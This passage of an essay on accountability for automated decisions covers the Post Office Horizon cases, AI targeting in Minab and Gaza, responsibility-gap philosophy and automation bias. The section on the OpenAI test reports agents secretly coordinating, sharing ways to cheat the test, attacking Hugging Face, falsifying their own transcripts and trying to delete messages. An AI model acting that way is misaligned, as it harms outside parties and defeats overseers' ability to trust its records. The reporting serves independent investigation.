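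The prosecution still had to prove guilt, but the presumption changed who had to raise the question of reliability. Section 69 would have required the Post Office to show that Horizon was working before relying on the £10,000 figure. Under the presumption, the subpostmaster first had to find some evidence that Horizon might not have been working. The Expert Witness Institute (EWI) explains that the burden shifted to the party relying on the software only after that.

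Subpostmasters could see the balance Horizon displayed but not any faults that affected it. Fujitsu, which built and ran Horizon, kept a log of known errors and a large archive of fault reports, and the Post Office failed to disclose relevant records to defendants. Notes of a 2010 meeting between the two organisations described a bug that had affected dozens of branches and recorded the risk it posed to court cases in which subpostmasters disputed Horizon's figures.

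In 2019, after a group of subpostmasters sued, the High Court found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon accounting system had caused false shortfalls many times. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021 because of failures in investigation and disclosure, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. Records that could have helped many defendants existed while their cases were still in court.

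The presumption has outlasted these judgments. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing it in January 2025. According to EWI, the ministry wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not material that a device merely records. The ministry also noted that making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow cases. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption rested on a mistake by the Law Commission. It cites a bug in the court service's own software that lost or overwrote evidence.

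In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, in an amendment printed in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. The presumption was still in place on 10 March, when Lord Beamish called it an absurdity, according to Parallel Parliament. He asked the minister to pursue the issue through the rules of procedure for both civil and criminal courts.

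The government has argued that the convictions resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. This is partly right, since a prosecutor who hides an error log could also give false assurances under section 69. But a defendant who doesn't know the log exists can't easily ask for it. A duty to demonstrate reliability would help most if it required disclosing known errors without being asked.

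### Seventy thousand messages between AI agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI later gave three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, access to its records over six days at its offices. They published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

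The researchers had a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. To estimate how much was missing from the transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They estimated that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, but that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of it because many had gaps. OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so this check could reveal accidental gaps more reliably than deliberate ones.

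The records established the main sequence of events. The board started on the evening of 8 July, and agents used it to share ways of cheating on the test. The attack on Hugging Face began to spread among them early on 11 July. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in. The agents lost access to Hugging Face's systems on 13 July.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had already worked out how to produce the answers but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. OpenAI had not switched on such a check.

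Much of the evidence for this motive comes from written reasoning, which can leave out what influenced a model. But the agents' behaviour also suggests this motive, since an agent that can already produce the answer has little reason to steal it.

The same belief led agents to tamper with their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the recorded action was not the one that had run. The researchers found only small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. They also saw agents try to delete messages from the board, apparently without success. Later deletions are possible because agents had gained administrator rights over the system hosting the board by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July.

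Another uncertainty is that the researchers relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens. This used about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the researchers took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change as a harmless one. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have if it had lied.

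OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates and could remove non-public information from the report, although the researchers say they flagged any important redaction. The researchers could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. They agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

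Readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong objected to these limits, and one called for the kind of access and editorial independence that the NTSB has. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the researchers back to see more data. The objections do little to undermine the account of that week's events, which rests on many, mostly consistent records. They matter more for judging whether it could happen again, since that depends on the questions the researchers agreed not to investigate.

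Agents were discussing how to cheat more than two days before the attack began, so their messages could have served as a warning. The investigation did not cover some questions about safeguards, including why nobody stopped the agents in time.

### A school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. A strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Newsweek also reports that Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Neither fact establishes that Maven proposed the school as a target.

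According to press reports citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November, so outsiders could not check these explanations against an official account.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). This is weak reassurance while the relevant evidence is not public. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). If Anthropic doesn't know, the answer probably depends on records that the military or Palantir holds.

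Several records could show what part the software played, if they exist:

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| The target's file, with the date of each image and report | Whether the intelligence was out of date, and whether newer information was available |
| Maven's log for this target | Whether the software proposed the site, ranked it or only displayed it |
| Claude's inputs and outputs, if anyone used it | Whether it summarised the evidence accurately and mentioned any doubts |
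| Versions and settings on that day | Whether the software matched what testers had approved |
| Checks against lists of protected sites | Whether the school was on a list, and whether anyone searched it |
| Warnings, with times and recipients | Who knew of a problem before the strike |
| The approval record | Who approved the strike, what they had on screen and for how long |

More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds or less. Several teams may have worked in parallel on targets they had prepared earlier, so the average doesn't show how long someone took to approve the Minab strike. The approval record for that strike could show the actual time.

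No single item would be enough. If the target file described the school as a military building, Maven could have processed the entry as designed, just as the benefit model correctly scored an out-of-date income. Investigators would then need to determine who was responsible for updating the file and whether the software gave users any sign of the information's age.

### What separates the five cases

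| Case | What the records settled | What remains uncertain | Whether useful information existed before the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | The airliner was climbing | Why crew members reported a descent, and whether it changed the decision | Yes, on the ship's consoles |
| Tempe | The software detected Herzberg but misjudged her path | Whether other software would have saved her | Yes, in the video of the operator |
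| Horizon | Software faults caused false shortfalls | The true state of many old branch accounts | Yes, in undisclosed error records |
| Hugging Face | The agents cooperated, and in what sequence | How the behaviour arose, and whether subtler tampering escaped notice | Yes, in the agents' messages |
| Minab | Nothing public about the software's role | Whether and how AI contributed | Officials cited in the press say so |

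The machine's records were right and people's accounts were wrong on the Vincennes and in Tempe, but the reverse was true with Horizon, so courts can't safely presume that either is more reliable. Investigators of the first two cases had a second source for some of the key facts, such as the airliner's altitude signal and the Volvo recordings. The subpostmasters' best second source was Fujitsu's error log, which the Post Office had not disclosed when it prosecuted them.

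Access also affected how far each inquiry could go. The NTSB could examine the car's software, Uber's management and Arizona's oversight because its remit covered all three. METR's researchers had far more data but were permitted to answer only seven questions. These five well-known cases are not a representative sample, but in at least four of them someone could have used the available information before the harm occurred. Better logging alone would not have shown the captain the altitude or a jury the error log.

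## Whether a complete record makes someone responsible

Suppose the benefit agency closes every gap in its records. The log now shows that a caseworker opened the claim that scored 0.7001 and clicked "confirm" eleven seconds later. The agency tells the tribunal that it can therefore say who is responsible. Its argument has three premises:

1. A complete trace identifies who acted.
2. Whoever acted could have understood and controlled the outcome.
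3. It is fair to make people answer for outcomes they could understand and control.

If all three are true, a complete trace always identifies someone who can fairly be made to answer for the decision. Accountability then requires only an authority with the power to make that person answer.

A trace usually identifies too many people, and it can't by itself show which of them is most responsible. The refusal depended on the caseworker, the official who chose the value 0.7000, the engineers who trained the model and whoever sent last year's income figure.

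The claim about control is weaker. The captain of the Vincennes ordered the missile launch, but he had been told the wrong altitude for the aircraft. Some philosophers argue that there may be nobody with enough control over a learned model to be responsible for its decisions.

The claim about fairness depends on what "answer for" means. It can mean explaining a decision, paying for the harm, or accepting blame and punishment, and these don't all require the same degree of control.

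### Outcomes that nobody could predict

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. A machine's manual transfers control from the maker to the user by stating what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

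It is harder to hold a manufacturer responsible for a machine that keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. The manufacturer also could not have removed all such errors, because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias uses the term *responsibility gap* for this growing class of machine actions, which nobody controls enough to be responsible for.

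The benefit model is an easier case because version 3.2 doesn't learn in use, so the agency can estimate its error rate before approving it. An official who approves a model knowing that it wrongly refuses 2% of eligible people has accepted those refusals. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee against any particular error, but the official can accept the refusals without knowing who will be wrongly refused. The responsibility gap is wider for systems that keep changing after their last test.

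Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, takes the argument to war. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned the buyer of the risk, and they built a machine whose choices they could not foresee. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
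- The commander accepted a risk, as commanders do with artillery shells that may land off target. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander did not control the choice.
- The machine itself is not something that people can meaningfully punish.

Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, and concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong. A complete log would not make anyone responsible, because it would only record a decision that no person made.

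### Who might still have to answer

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, argues that such arguments are incoherent because they treat a weapon as making genuine decisions while denying that it could be responsible for them. If the weapon is only a machine, its behaviour results from human decisions, and people can be held responsible for those. This is persuasive for most existing systems, and Sparrow takes no position on how much autonomy real weapons have. The reply doesn't settle which of the many human decisions behind a weapon deserve blame.

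A commander could be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does because they decided to deploy it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, discuss Roorda's proposal, which relies on NATO's targeting procedures. Roorda argues that commanders who follow these procedures will use such a weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and that a commander who uses it elsewhere is culpable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that commanders may be unable to understand a weapon even if a procedure requires them to. A commander would have to judge whether the weapon can obey the law where it is deployed, whether staff could switch it off in time, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

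Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This guarantees that someone will be named as responsible, and a general who has agreed to this may think harder before deploying the weapon. But it no longer ties responsibility to control, and agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone deserve it.

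Institutions can also take responsibility. A government can investigate, explain, compensate and change its practice even if no individual deserves punishment, much as the European Space Agency answered for the Ariane 5 failure. But a government can't stand trial for a war crime at the International Criminal Court, which tries only individuals. The responsibility gap is therefore much more serious for blame and punishment than for explanation and compensation.

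### What "tracing" requires of a person

Campaigners and diplomats often say that weapons must remain under *meaningful human control*, but they have lacked a precise account of what that means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for such control, which they adapt from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background fails this condition. It was accurate on its usual pictures, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The benefit model would fail in a similar way if the law considered only income but the model refused people because they had claimed before.

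The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The term comes from cases such as that of a drunk driver, who has lost control of the car by the time of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

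Requiring one person to understand both a system's limits and their own responsibility for its decisions is a much stronger demand than traceability. Suppose the supplier's engineers know that the model handles irregular incomes badly but assume that caseworkers will catch the mistakes. The caseworkers know they are responsible for refusals but believe the model is reliable. The log may be complete, yet nobody has both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

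They also stress that tracing is meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, not only to find someone to blame after an accident. The agency could keep evidence of this, such as a record that a named official studied the test results and passed an examination on the model's limits before approving the threshold. Somebody would still have to decide how much understanding is enough, which the Pentagon's requirement of "appropriate" understanding also does not specify.

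A decision can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of the weapon, and is culpable because of that control.

### When the nearest operator takes the blame

People can also hold the wrong person responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator closest to an accident takes the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

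One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on their errors. Elish points out that automation had also left pilots with less practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them in an emergency.

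The legal aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this pattern. Investigators faulted both Uber and the operator, but prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They did charge the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Detailed logs can strengthen the tendency to hold the operator responsible. They often record an operator's actions second by second, while a decision to cut staff or delay emergency braking may take up only a few lines in meeting minutes. An investigator who follows the most detailed evidence will therefore examine the operator's conduct first.

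### What a click on "confirm" is worth

Recorded human approval is the hardest case for the agency's argument because the log appears to show what accountability needs, a named person who could have said no. But the log doesn't show what that person understood, and they may have been subject to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without adequately checking it. The EU AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of this tendency.

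Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
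| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every image had a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have graded the same images alone. Some of the difference may also come from harder images. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who did a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. The aid was highly but not perfectly reliable. When it failed to point out an event, the students using it missed the event more often than the students who had no aid.

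If qualified doctors often accept wrong suggestions from software, a caseworker's click to approve a recommendation is weak evidence of independent judgement. The caseworker may still have been careless, but an agency that knew about automation bias and still gave caseworkers eleven seconds per claim would share the blame.

### Lavender and the twenty-second review

One disputed account of recorded approval comes from the war in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, cites six Israeli intelligence officers who described an AI system of the same name that marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. According to Fortune (2024), the sources said it gave people scores from 1 to 100.

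One officer described people as a "rubber stamp" for the machine and reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Abraham reports that officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence, although they knew the system erred in about 10% of cases. According to Ynetnews, the sources said the 10% figure came from random sampling by an intelligence unit, and that the military then approved extensive use of the system.

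If the error rate held for everyone the system marked, it marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people wrongly. Confirming that a target was male would catch only the errors in which the target was a woman. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. These figures don't show how many people the military attacked, because a person could be marked without being bombed.

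The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian, denying that it uses an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives approved for attack. The IDF also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm.

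The Israeli military and the officers contradict each other about what the software did. They may both be partly right about human review, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they say happened. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) finds the accounts partly compatible and says the open question is what analysis followed the software's initial assessment. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully judge the reports unless the military gives them access to its systems.

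More testimony has appeared since. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) describes a film based on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel. The film also draws on earlier reporting, so it isn't a fully independent check, and testimony can't replace the records themselves. If the military kept such records, they could settle part of the dispute:

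| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The approval, with account and time | That someone using the account approved the target | Whether that person checked anything |
| How long the file was open | Whether 20-second reviews were common | Whether colleagues had already studied the target |
| Which intelligence reports the reviewer opened | Whether the reviewer could have seen the evidence | Whether the reviewer understood it |
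| Recommendations that the reviewer rejected | Whether review ever changed the result | Whether the rejections were correct |

An officer's rejections may be the most revealing part of the record. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and the errors are independent, an officer who approved 100 in a row almost certainly approved some errors, because the chance that all 100 were correct is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The record would not show whether a careful officer could have spotted them.

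Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues more broadly that when officers approve thousands of targets in seconds, a human signature on each strike reveals little about who is being killed or why. The article is a polemic against the war, and the military disputes its premise about speed. But the criticism applies to any system of case-by-case approval. Each file may look defensible when the decision that mattered was to accept a 10% error rate for all of them, and the person who made that decision may not appear in any file.

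### Remedies and their costs

An organisation could record what each reviewer saw, which documents they opened and how long they took. This would expose eleven-second reviews, and it would also protect a reviewer whose screen had hidden the crucial fact. But the time a review takes is a poor measure of how much thought went into it. An experienced caseworker may need only a few seconds for an obvious case, and a reviewer required to spend two minutes can open the file and wait. These records also add to the already detailed evidence about operators, so the organisation should also record who set the workload.

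Planted errors test reviewers more directly. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. The benefit agency could add invented claims with obvious mistakes to the queue and measure how many its caseworkers catch. This may overstate how many real errors they catch if planted errors are more common than real ones. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. Planted errors can also be dangerous, since an invented military target could lead to a real strike if nobody removed it in time. Armed forces could run the test on a separate system, though reviewers might then realise it was a test.

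*Strict liability* makes an organisation pay for harm whether or not anyone was at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that it requires only a fairly simple causal connection, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention. Claimants would not have to identify the culpable person, and the agency would have a reason to reduce errors. The objection is that an organisation can pay without explaining what went wrong. An insured company may treat compensation as a running cost, and a public agency pays with taxpayers' money. Some victims would also get nothing, since US law bars claims against the government that arise from wartime combat.

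The last remedy concerns missing records. Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened. In the Horizon cases, that burden fell largely on the subpostmasters. A court could instead place it on whoever should have kept the record. *Armory v Delamirie* (1722) is a precedent. A chimney sweep's boy took a jewel to a goldsmith, who would not return the stone. The judge told the jury to assume the stone was of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced it. Similarly, under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, courts must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered. The defendant can rebut the presumption.

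Presuming that missing records were unfavourable gives organisations a strong reason to keep them, but it can penalise honest accidents. For this reason, US federal rules allow a judge to tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if a party intended to deprive the other side of them. A harsher rule might tempt organisations to fill gaps with invented entries. Using the presumption to convict an individual would also be unfair, since the prosecution has to prove guilt.

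The presumption suits a claim against an organisation better. If the agency had lost the log of the caseworker's review, the tribunal could presume that no review took place and set the refusal aside. The claimant would get a new decision without the tribunal having to find that the caseworker had done anything wrong.
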